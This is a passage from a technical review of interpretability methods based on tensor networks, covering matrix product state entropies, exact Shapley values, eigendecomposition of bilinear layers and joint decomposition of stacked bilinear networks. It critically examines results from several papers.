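The basic object for reading a single chain is the reduced density matrix. For feature i, with Ψ scaled so that Z = 1, it is

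ρ(s, s′) = Σ Ψ(s, rest) Ψ(s′, rest),

where the sum runs over all values of the other features. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the feature's values. Its eigenvalues are the weights p_k for the cut between this feature and all the others, and their Shannon entropy is the single-site entropy. Researchers use this entropy to measure how strongly a feature is involved with the rest.

Take a log of computer events with three yes-or-no features: whether a process runs as administrator (x₁), whether it started from a system folder (x₂), and whether the event occurred in an even-numbered minute (x₃). Suppose x₁ and x₂ always agree, both being 0 in 90 per cent of events and 1 in the other 10 per cent, while x₃ behaves like a fair coin. A suitable chain has

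Ψ(0, 0, x₃) = √0.45 ≈ 0.671 and Ψ(1, 1, x₃) = √0.05 ≈ 0.224,

with all other entries zero. It needs a bond dimension of 2 between x₁ and x₂ but only 1 between x₂ and x₃.

The probability that x₁ = 1 is 0.1, and it rises to 1 if we know that x₂ = 1. The matrix ρ for x₁ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.325, and x₂ has the same entropy. For x₃, the minute, all four entries of ρ are 0.5, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the entropy is zero. This correctly shows that the minute is independent of the other features.

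Now make Ψ(1, 1, 1) negative, which leaves every probability the same. But the off-diagonal entries of ρ for x₃ fall from 0.45 + 0.05 to 0.45 − 0.05, its eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.1, and its entropy rises to 0.325. The mutual information between two features can change too if we calculate it from entropies, as S(A) + S(B) − S(AB), instead of from probabilities:

| Quantity | All signs positive | One sign negative |
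|---|---|---|
| Entropy of x₁, and of x₂ | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Entropy of x₃ | 0 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information of x₁ and x₂, from probabilities | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| The same, from entropies | 0.650 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information of x₁ and x₃, from probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| The same, from entropies | 0 | 0.325 |

A feature's single-site entropy can be positive even when the feature is statistically independent of all the others, because the entropy depends on the signs of the MPS amplitudes, which don't affect the probabilities. Han and colleagues warn that training may introduce such signs and raise the entanglement unnecessarily. Probabilities, conditional probabilities and ordinary mutual information avoid this problem, and all of them can be computed exactly from a single MPS.

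Single-site entropy also depends on how much a feature varies, because it can't exceed the Shannon entropy of the feature's values. If x₁ and x₂ were both 1 in 1 per cent of events and both 0 in the rest, their entropies would be 0.056, although each would still determine the other.

### Explaining alerts in computer security

Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024), in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, applied these readings to real logs. All three work at Multiverse Computing, which develops tensor-network software. Their data contained 674,704 events from five days, including 1,007 from reported incidents. They encoded each event as 23 features and trained a generative MPS, with a bond dimension of about 120, on the first 70 per cent of the harmless events. The model flags an event if it assigns the event a probability below a threshold.

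On average it flagged 83.5 per cent of the incident events and 1.39 per cent of the harmless ones, and it detected every type of attack. If these averages hold for the pooled test data, it would raise about 840 correct alerts and 2,800 false ones, so roughly three alerts in four would be false. It would still save an analyst a great deal of searching. Aizpurua and colleagues also report a "detection precision" of 92.3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless they define precision in an unusual way.

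The conditional probabilities are the most informative quantities to read from the model. For example, the most common value of feature 1 has a probability of 0.54 overall and 0.78 when feature 21 is 0. An analyst can make this comparison for any pair of features without training another model.

Single-site entropy is less useful here. Aizpurua and colleagues interpret an entropy below 0.2 as a sign that a feature is largely independent of the others. Feature 2, the path of the parent process, is one of three such features, but it is also among the best indicators of an attack. The average probability of its value is 0.87 in harmless events and 0.03 in attacks. A feature that nearly always takes one value has low entropy, and its rare values stand out for the same reason, so ranking features by entropy would have put one of the most useful near the bottom.

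To explain an individual alert, they write an event's probability as the product of the probabilities of its feature values, which is correct only if the features are independent. In the three-feature example, the product gives the event (1, 0, 0) a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, although that event never occurs. It gives (1, 1, 0) a probability of 0.005, when the true value is 0.05. An explanation based on single features would therefore miss an attack that combines ordinary values in an unusual way. The exact method is to multiply conditional probabilities, each given the features before it, as Han and colleagues do to generate images.

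### Stable scores in a study of brain scans

Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*, trained MPS classifiers on brain scans of 383 people: 128 with schizophrenia, 128 with bipolar disorder and 127 healthy controls. They used 30 measurements of grey matter and repeated each experiment on 15 random divisions of the people into training and test sets. XGBoost, the method based on decision trees, served as the comparison:

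| Task | MPS, median accuracy | XGBoost, median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder or control | 65% | 59% |
| Schizophrenia or control | 67% | 71% |

Only the difference on bipolar disorder was statistically significant. Pomarico and colleagues measured the MPS's accuracy at its best sweep, which would favour the MPS if they chose that sweep using the test data.

Pomarico and colleagues then compared each brain region's single-site entropy in the MPS with its Shapley value from XGBoost, which measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction. The entropies varied less across the 15 divisions than the Shapley values did. They present this stability as evidence that the entropy reliably measures how far the model has integrated a feature.

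Stability doesn't show that a score is right, though, since a score that gave every region the same number in every run would be perfectly stable and useless. The measured entropies came fairly close to this, as they were large and nearly uniform across regions (the maximum possible is ln 2). High entropy may not require learning, because the chains start from random values, and in a typical random quantum state of 30 two-level particles every single-site entropy is very close to ln 2. Measuring the entropies before training, or after training on shuffled diagnoses, would show how much of the result depends on the task.

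The comparison also changes both the model and the score, so it can't show which of them accounts for the difference. Because each training set contains 80 per cent of the same people, any score that mainly reflects the data will vary little.

Pomarico and colleagues note that entropy measures integration, not contribution to the output. They also built networks from the correlations between pairs of features in the trained chain. These networks did distinguish between regions, with Heschl's gyrus (an auditory area) and parts of the insula and frontal cortex as stable hubs. Earlier studies had linked the same regions to both disorders, which is better evidence than stability alone. A more direct test would be to scramble each region's measurements in turn and see whether accuracy falls most for the highest-scoring regions.

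### Exact Shapley values for tensor trains

A fairer comparison would calculate Shapley values for the MPS itself. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that one can do this exactly and efficiently. (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to machine learning.)

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with n features and a particular input, let V(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep their values from that input and the others take random values from the data distribution. The Shapley value of feature i is

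φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i. This is the average change in V when feature i joins, taken over every order in which the features could join.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, outputs 0 otherwise, and ignores x₃. If the bits are independent and fair, V is ¼ with no features fixed, ½ with either x₁ or x₂ fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed at 1. Feature x₁ adds ¼ if it joins before x₂ and ½ if it joins after, so its Shapley value is ⅜. The value is also ⅜ for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The three values add up to ¾, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of ¼.

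With 30 features there are 2^29, or about 537 million, sets S for each feature, and every V(S) is itself an average over many inputs. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the calculation is at least as hard, for general tensor networks, as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. It becomes tractable when the model and the data distribution are both tensor trains, or MPS, because every ingredient then fits into a single chain:

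- The weight of a set S depends only on its size. A chain can therefore produce all the weights by keeping track of which feature it is scoring and how many features have joined so far, with a bond dimension of n².
- At each position, a small tensor acts as a switch. It passes on either the feature's actual value or a random one.
- The model and the data distribution supply one tensor each per position.

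Merging the tensors at each position gives one long chain, whose bond dimension is at most the product of the separate ones. Contracting this chain sums over all the sets and all the random inputs at once. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and with enough parallel processors the time grows only as a power of its logarithm. The product of the bond dimensions can still be large, reaching 90,000 with 30 features and a bond dimension of 10 for both the model and the data, although many of the merged tensors' entries are zero.

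Exact calculation removes sampling error, but this version of Shapley values still isn't suitable for every purpose, because it draws the random features independently of the fixed ones. In the event log, it would combine x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, which never occur together, so the explanation would depend partly on the model's output for impossible events. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge such criticisms and say they aim only to determine how hard Shapley values are to compute, not to defend them.

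### Binarized neural networks

The same paper extends the method to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Each neuron counts how many of its inputs match its weights and switches on if the count reaches a threshold R. A chain that reads the inputs one at a time can reproduce a layer by keeping a running count for each neuron. With W neurons and counts up to R, its memory needs about R^W possible states.

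The theorems show that calculating exact Shapley values is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, so limiting depth alone doesn't help. If the width is fixed, the calculation takes polynomial time, but the exponent can grow with the width. If both the width and the thresholds stay small, the calculation is efficient at any depth. With R = 10, a width of 5 gives 100,000 combinations and a width of 100 gives 10^100. Language models are thousands of units wide and their activations are not binary, so this result doesn't make exact Shapley values practical to calculate for them.

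### Dependence on order and the lack of a standard measure

The order of the features affects the size of the chain and can also change the function it learns. For a fixed function Ψ, the single-site entropies and probabilities are the same in every order. But training drops small singular values at every step, and which ones it drops depends on the order. Two chains trained on the same data with different feature orders can therefore give different entropies and probabilities.

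Researchers have several partial remedies. Stoudenmire and Schwab used a zigzag path through the image to keep neighbouring pixels close together, and Aizpurua and colleagues suggest placing features with high mutual information side by side. Tree and grid layouts depend less on a single line. Valverde and colleagues cite a tree that reached 89.9 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and a grid that matched ordinary feed-forward networks on small image benchmarks with far fewer parameters. Trees, including those that some deep bilinear networks unfold into, keep the exact readings, but grids generally lose them. With any layout, training the same model with several random feature orders would show which readings are stable.

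A harder objection to answer is that there is no agreed way to measure how interpretable these models are. Valverde and colleagues find no standard metrics or protocols, and little validation on complex real-world models. They also describe quantities such as entropy and mutual information as precise measures of what a model captures, but the sign example shows that one can calculate an entropy precisely and still misjudge a feature. A basic protocol could test whether each score separates the features that matter from the rest on artificial data with known dependencies.

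Valverde and colleagues add that the interpretability guarantees apply to models built as tensor networks, but not necessarily to neural networks converted into tensor form, for example to compress them.

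## Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

Researchers can read a matrix product state classifier because the whole model is a tensor network, but such models perform worse than ordinary networks even on small images. A bilinear layer replaces only one part of an ordinary network and has an exact tensor form, so its weights show which pairs of inputs raise or lower an output.

### Why elementwise functions get in the way

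That part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). In a transformer, MLP layers alternate with attention layers and hold about two thirds of the weights. A simple MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and then applies a fixed function σ, such as the rectifier, to each entry of the result.

Sharkey (2023) explained in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* why the second step makes the weights hard to read. One can write the layer's output as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and m(x) is σ(Wx) divided by Wx. With a rectifier, m(x) is 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. The factor Wx is linear and easy to study, but the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x, which assumes the computation one wants to explain.

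In a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, 0.5 if x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 1, and nothing if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The effect of x₁ depends on all the other inputs together, so listing the effects of single inputs or pairs can't describe the neuron.

Sharkey proposed using bilinear layers instead, which language-model researchers had already tried for other reasons:

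g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

The factor multiplying Wx is now Vx, which is also linear in x, so every output is a sum of contributions from pairs of inputs, and one can study each pair separately. Sharkey's note was theoretical and left open whether the pairs in a trained network would make sense to a person.

### From two weight matrices to an interaction matrix

Multiplying out the two factors for neuron a gives

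g_a(x) = (Σ_i w_ai x_i)(Σ_j v_aj x_j) = Σ_ij b_aij x_i x_j, with b_aij = w_ai v_aj.

The numbers b_aij form a tensor with three indices, one for the neuron and two for the inputs. With 512 inputs and 512 neurons it has about 134 million entries, but the 524,288 weights in W and V determine them all. Its tensor network consists of W and V joined through the same three-index tensor that appears in the pooling steps of convolutional arithmetic circuits.

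People usually care about some combination of neurons, such as the score for the digit 5. If that score gives neuron a the weight u_a, contracting the tensor with u leaves a matrix:

Q_ij = Σ_a u_a b_aij, and score = Σ_ij Q_ij x_i x_j = xᵀQx.

Q is the interaction matrix for the output direction u.

Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, the score depends only on the sum Q_ij + Q_ji, and one can replace both entries with their average. This discards the antisymmetric part of Q, a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. It contributes nothing, because xᵀAx is a single number equal to its own negative. What remains is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ_k and perpendicular eigenvectors v_k of length one (which are not the rows of V). The score becomes

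xᵀQx = Σ_k λ_k (v_kᵀx)².

Each term compares the input with one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. Terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the score, and terms with negative ones can only lower it. Because of the square, an input that matches the negative of a pattern changes the score as much as one that matches the pattern itself.

### The product x₁x₂ by hand

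A neuron that multiplies two inputs has the row (1, 0) in W and the row (0, 1) in V. Its matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the symmetric part has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvalues are ½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Therefore

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Both results equal x₁x₂.

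The interaction appears as a pair of eigenvalues with equal size and opposite sign, and only the two eigenvectors together represent "x₁ and x₂". Conversely, any expression λp² − μn², with λ and μ positive, factors into (√λ p + √μ n)(√λ p − √μ n), so a positive and a negative term always amount to one product of two linear quantities.

### How much of this is physics

Tensor notation makes it easy to see that one can contract the output index first and study the remaining matrix Q. The notation is more useful when several bilinear layers are stacked. For a single layer, xᵀQx is a quadratic form, and mathematicians were diagonalizing quadratic forms long before tensor networks existed. The method uses no renormalization or entanglement entropy.

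Entropy would be misleading here because matrices that compute the same function can have different entropies. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and its symmetric part both compute x₁x₂, but the first has one nonzero singular value and zero entropy, while the second has two equal singular values and an entropy of ln 2. To count the important eigenvalues, researchers have used (Σ|λ|)²/Σλ², which equals n when n eigenvalues have the same absolute value and the rest are zero. For singular values, e^S gives the corresponding count.

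### Eigenvectors for digits and clothing

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) applied the decomposition to trained networks. Its MNIST digit classifier turns 784 pixels into 512 numbers with an embedding matrix, passes them through one bilinear layer, and computes ten scores, one per digit, with a final matrix. Each digit therefore has its own interaction matrix with 512 eigenvectors, and the embedding matrix converts each eigenvector into an image.

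Only a few eigenvalues are large. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part of the digit. Negative eigenvectors tend to respond to strokes that would make the image a different digit, such as the stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. In a model trained on Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

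A pattern that resembles a 5 is weak evidence by itself, since the average of all the 5s in the training set also resembles a 5. The decomposition is more informative about individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions to the scores for 5, 6 and 8. The model still classified it correctly, because the negative terms lowered the score for 5 far less than the scores for 6 and 8. A 2 with a flat top and a steep diagonal matched the leading pattern for 7, and the model called it a 7. The terms add up exactly to the score, so one can calculate how much of the score an explanation based on a few terms leaves out.

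### Agreement between runs and the number of eigenvectors needed

Pearce and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, five times each, and compared their eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with larger networks generally agreeing better. Two random directions in the 784-pixel space would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The eigenvectors therefore depend much more on the task and the training method than on the random starting weights.

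Few eigenvectors are enough to classify the digits. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), keeping only the ten largest of 300 eigenvalues per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. In the 2025 experiments, networks with between 30 and 1,000 dimensions lost similar amounts of accuracy when reduced to the same small number of eigenvectors. These results show that the network's answers depend mostly on those eigenvectors, which can't be established just by seeing that they look like digits.

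### Overfitting and adversarial masks

The pictures also show when a network has overfitted its training set. When the network was trained without added noise, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, which few digits reach. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Test accuracy was 97.6 per cent without noise, 98.1 per cent with moderate noise, and 97.2 per cent when the noise was about three times as strong as an average digit. One model trained with noise scored 97.8 per cent, so close to the model without noise that accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the difference.

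The effect of noise on rank is less clear. According to the paper's main text, more noise lowers the effective number of eigenvalues, but according to its appendix, noise raises that number and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers it. Either way, how readable the weights are depends on the network's training as well as its architecture.

Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to build masks, fixed patterns that, when added to any image, should make the network misclassify it as a chosen digit. They computed the masks from a pseudoinverse of a set of leading eigenvectors, which gives for each eigenvector a mask that activates it and none of the others in the set. Adding an eigenvector directly works poorly, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap and one pattern can activate several.

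The masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they made the network classify more images as 3s, although they don't look like a 3 to a person. For a network trained without noise, the team also made a mask confined to edge pixels that fewer than 1 per cent of the images use. They constructed both kinds of mask without any training and without running the network. This is the best evidence from the image experiments that the eigenvectors play a role in the computation, because masks derived from the weights changed the network's behaviour in the intended direction and had a larger effect than a random control.

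### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

In 2023 Stephen Casper challenged interpretability researchers to work out the rule that a small MNIST classifier had learned. The network labeled an image "true" if it resembled a particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods, using the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

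The eigenvector method doesn't apply to the original network, which isn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. They took the score for "true" minus the score for "false" as the output direction. The largest eigenvalue was 0.19 and the rest were no bigger than 0.04. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue was a picture of the hidden 1.

This test has a known right answer, which is rare in the field. But its rule suits the method unusually well, and a less symmetrical rule would have been a harder test. With pixel values measured from mid-grey, the negative of an image is −1 times the image. Squaring the overlap with one pattern therefore detects both the pattern and its negative, so a single term λ(vᵀx)² captures nearly the whole rule.

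The network also needed biases, constants added before the multiplication. The layer then computes (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which contains linear and constant terms as well as products of pairs of inputs. A network needs these additional terms to compare a similarity with a threshold. The same analysis works if we append a constant 1 to the input and treat it as another feature.

### Networks that are not exactly bilinear

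A quadratic description can also work for an ordinary network, at least for digits. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the quadratic function closest to a given MLP for Gaussian inputs. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, this approximation explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs on artificial images with the same means and covariances as the digits. The top eigenvector for the digit 3 again resembled a 3.

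The size of the exact calculation limits this approach. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct pairs of pixels, counting each pixel paired with itself, and the calculation needs a table of about 95 billion entries, the square of that number. Belrose and Rigg therefore had to start from a simpler input distribution and improve the fit by gradient descent. Their method is also of little use when the best quadratic fits poorly, a problem that doesn't arise for a bilinear layer because it is quadratic by construction.

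As a compromise, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) puts a mild activation function back into the layer and computes eigenvectors from its weights as before. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer, although the terms no longer add up exactly to the score. The paper's comparison also shows that an exact decomposition can come with lower accuracy. The bilinear network matched the others on digits, at about 98 per cent, but reached 84.6 per cent on clothing, compared with 86.2 per cent for the paper's own function and 86.8 per cent for two standard ones.

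### Interactions between features in a language model

The outputs of an MLP layer inside a language model have no labels like "5", so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers in a six-layer transformer. The transformer has 33 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

If the input dictionary represents features i and j by directions f_i and f_j, and Q is the interaction matrix for one output feature, then i and j interact with strength f_iᵀQf_j. The pair contributes this strength times the activations of both input features to the output feature. A dictionary in this model has 2,048 features, so each output feature has about 2.1 million possible input pairs. But the SAEs allow only 30 features to be active at each token, so at most 465 pairs contribute there.

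There is no such exact number for ordinary MLP layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) estimates interactions in them by multiplying a measure of how much two components of the weights connect to the same neurons by a measure of how often both are strongly active on a sample of text. The paper describes the result as crude.

The main example is a circuit in the fourth layer that reverses sentiment after words such as "not" and "never". One output feature, which Pearce and colleagues call "not-good", is active on negations and makes words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that favour negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature is active only when both are present, like a logical AND. A second output feature does the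 opposite, and its direction is almost exactly opposite to the first (cosine similarity −0.975).

The interaction matrix for "not-good" has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, as with x₁x₂, so together they describe a product of negation and sentiment. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel out.

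These two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 58 per cent of the variance, so much of the feature's behaviour remains unexplained. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit. They checked it by correlation and did not delete the two eigenvectors to see whether the model stopped reversing sentiment, so the evidence is weaker than for the adversarial masks.

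### Low-rank approximations and the choice of dictionary

To see whether this circuit was typical, Pearce and colleagues approximated many output features in the TinyStories transformer and in two models with 162 million and 335 million weights trained on web text. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, counting only tokens where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. They take this as evidence that reading weights is viable even in large language models, but the largest model they tested is small by current standards.

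The result depends heavily on the SAE. For one layer of the largest model, the team trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured how well two eigenvectors approximated their features:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the SAE | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

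The language model's weights were the same in all five cases. The SAEs scored almost equally well on the usual measure of quality, but the mean correlation more than tripled, so low rank is partly a property of the directions the SAE picks out. The trend could mean that longer training finds the directions the layer really uses, but the correlation was still rising when the experiment stopped.

Using SAEs also brings back the dependence on data that reading weights was supposed to avoid. An SAE learns its dictionary from a sample of text, so the analysis will miss any features that the sample never activates, even if it computes the interactions between the others exactly. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) similarly object that one can't interpret an SAE without reference to its inputs. They replace it with an autoencoder whose features are quadratic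 functions. One can analyse those features from their weights, though training the autoencoder still requires data.

### What the output direction changes

Even in an image classifier, the eigenvectors depend on the choice of output direction. Suppose a layer has two outputs, x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. The eigenvectors for the first are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those for the second lie at 45 degrees to them. For an equal mixture of the two outputs, the eigenvectors lie at 22.5 degrees to the axes, so the layer has no single set of eigenvectors.

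A standard digit classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its ten scores. Adding the same quadratic function to all ten scores would leave every prediction unchanged but could change every eigenvector. Subtracting the average of the ten interaction matrices from each matrix would remove this ambiguity.

Pearce and colleagues (2024) found that in a one-layer language model, the eigenvectors for the word "swim" mostly picked up grammatical patterns that would suit any verb. When they subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, they found more specific patterns, such as one for sentences about aquatic animals.

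To avoid choosing a direction, one can flatten the whole tensor into a matrix, with outputs on one side and pairs of inputs on the other, and compute its SVD. When Pearce and colleagues did this for the digits, the most important direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical line, from 5, which has a strong horizontal one. They judged the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits.

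The decomposition also depends on the input coordinates, because stretching some of them changes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, much as it changes entropy. Pixels are the obvious coordinates for an image classifier, but there is no equally obvious choice inside a language model.

### When features are not perpendicular

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, even if the features the network uses are not. Suppose a score is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are patterns of length one at an angle of 60 degrees. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The decomposition is exact, but its leading eigenvector blends a and b, and neither pattern is itself an eigenvector.

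The digit networks show signs of such blending. In the 2024 paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to a horizontal line in the middle probably cancels this activation. Another eigenvector for 1 represented digits slanting one way in its positive part and the other way in its negative part. For "swim", the leading eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to" and to phrases about putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

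The problem is more serious in language models, because they are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions, and such features can't all be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary methods to the tensor itself, which wouldn't require perpendicular features. Another option is to interpret groups of eigenvectors together. In the example with a and b, the two eigenvectors span the same plane as the original patterns. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model activations. The input subspace that its autoencoders recover is stable, although the individual components within it vary.

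## Deep stacks of bilinear layers: joint decomposition and comparison of whole networks

The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix describe one bilinear layer. If that layer feeds another, the scores become a polynomial of higher degree in the original input, and no single matrix holds the coefficients. Researchers have used tensor networks to analyze all the layers at once, either to simplify a network or to measure how similar two networks are.

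### Unfolding a stack into a tree

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, introduced the χ-net, which consists of an embedding matrix e, a stack of L bilinear layers and an output matrix u. Each bilinear layer uses its input twice, so with two layers the scores are

u f₂( f₁(ex, ex), f₁(ex, ex) ),

where f₁ and f₂ are linear in each of their two arguments. The input x appears four times here, and 2^L times with L layers. If we treat these copies as separate inputs, the formula describes a tree tensor network with 2^L leaves, in which all the tensors at the same level are identical. Levine and colleagues duplicated inputs in the same way to analyse overlapping windows.

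The tree is used only for analysis. When the network runs, it computes each layer once and uses the result twice. The full tensor for three layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels would have more than 10^24 entries per class, but the χ-net stores only one small set of weights per layer.

Without biases, an L-layer stack produces only terms of degree exactly 2^L. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds all the lower degrees, so three layers give a polynomial of degree up to 8. Every leaf of the tree receives the whole image, so a cut through the tree separates copies of the image. The minimal-cut bounds for convolutional circuits therefore don't limit the correlations between regions of the image here.

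Stacking also makes training less stable. Without constant terms, doubling the input to three bilinear layers multiplies the output by 2⁸ = 256. CompInterp, an informal online tutorial on χ-nets, recommends dividing each vector by its own length, but this isn't a polynomial operation. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average length, a fixed number that they merge into the weights after training. The tutorial warns that an average may not be enough when the lengths vary a lot.

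### Decomposing all the layers together

Decomposing each layer separately can mislead, even in a linear network. Suppose the first layer outputs two signals with strengths 10 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.01 and 5. An SVD of the first layer ranks the first signal far above the second, although the first contributes only 0.1 to the output and the second contributes 5.

The ODT algorithm (orthogonalization, diagonalization and truncation) ranks the directions at every bond by their effect on the whole network. It adapts the hierarchical SVD, which numerical analysts developed for tree tensor networks around 2010. With h dimensions at each bond, the three stages are as follows:

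1. *Orthogonalize, from the input upwards.* Make each layer symmetric in its two inputs and flatten it into a matrix with h rows, one for each output, and h² columns, one for each pair of inputs. Factor this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. Keep Q as the new layer and multiply R into both inputs of the next layer. The function stays the same, and whatever is not orthogonal ends up in the output matrix.

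2. *Diagonalize, from the output downwards.* Start with the Gram matrix G = uᵀu, which contains the inner products of the output matrix's columns. Then pass it down through each layer f:

   G_below(j, j′) = Σ f(l; j, k) G_above(l, l′) f(l′; j′, k),

   summing over k, l and l′. The eigenvectors of each Gram matrix are the directions to keep or discard at that bond, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values across it.

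3. *Truncate.* Keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues and merge the projections into the neighbouring layers.

After the first stage, the second takes little computation. Multiplying the network by its transpose reduces everything below a bond to an identity matrix, so the Gram matrix depends only on the layers above. All copies of a bond also have the same Gram matrix, so the algorithm works through L layers instead of 2^L branches.

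One can bound the truncation error in advance. The unfolded tree has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds, or 15 for three layers. If the discarded eigenvalues at each bond add up to at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of that bond's total, the truncated tensor differs from the original by at most a fraction ε of the original's length. For a three-layer network, the error stays within 10 per cent if at most about 0.07 per cent of the total is discarded at each bond. (The paper prints this condition with the squares of the eigenvalues, which would allow much larger errors when there are many small ones.) The bound applies only to the tensor, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work.

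The number of steps grows as L·h⁴, because each layer needs a few operations such as factoring a matrix with h rows and h² columns, which takes about h⁴ steps. Memory grows as h³, and Dooms and colleagues expect it to become the limiting factor before computing time does. At h = 256, the width they used, one flattened layer has about 17 million entries.

### Results on street numbers

Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer χ-net on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. The network classified about 85 per cent of the test images correctly. ODT could remove about 70 per cent of the bond dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90 per cent with a small drop in accuracy.

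They also compared the effective number of dimensions at each bond with the number from an SVD of each layer separately:

| Bond | Separate SVDs | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

No layer has low rank by itself, so the simplicity appears only when one takes the rest of the network into account. This is better evidence for tensor networks than most of the cases so far, because the method revealed structure that can't be seen from the ordinary matrix rank of each layer. But SVD is only one possible baseline. The principal components of the network's activations on real images might also have identified the unused directions, though computing them requires data.

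The smallest numbers in the table come partly from the constant input, which dominates the early bonds. When Dooms and colleagues left it out, they found about 14 effective dimensions at every bond. That is still far fewer than estimated from the separate SVDs, though the gap is smaller than 2.1 against 83.4.

The constant also helps explain what the early layers do. Multiplying a feature by 1 leaves it unchanged, so interactions with the constant are linear. They make up about 90 per cent of the norm of the first two layers, so these layers mostly add up features, and most of the multiplication between features happens in the third. However, this figure depends on the units of the input. If we multiply the pixel values by ten and divide their weights by ten, the network computes the same scores, but those weights shrink relative to the weights on the constant. A more direct check would be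 to delete the nonlinear entries of the first two layers and measure the accuracy.

The near-linearity made the network easier to interpret. Dooms and colleagues computed eigenvectors for each digit in the third layer and traced them back to the pixels through the linear parts of the first two layers. The resulting images were recognizable digits. This shortcut wouldn't work in a network whose early layers multiply features together.

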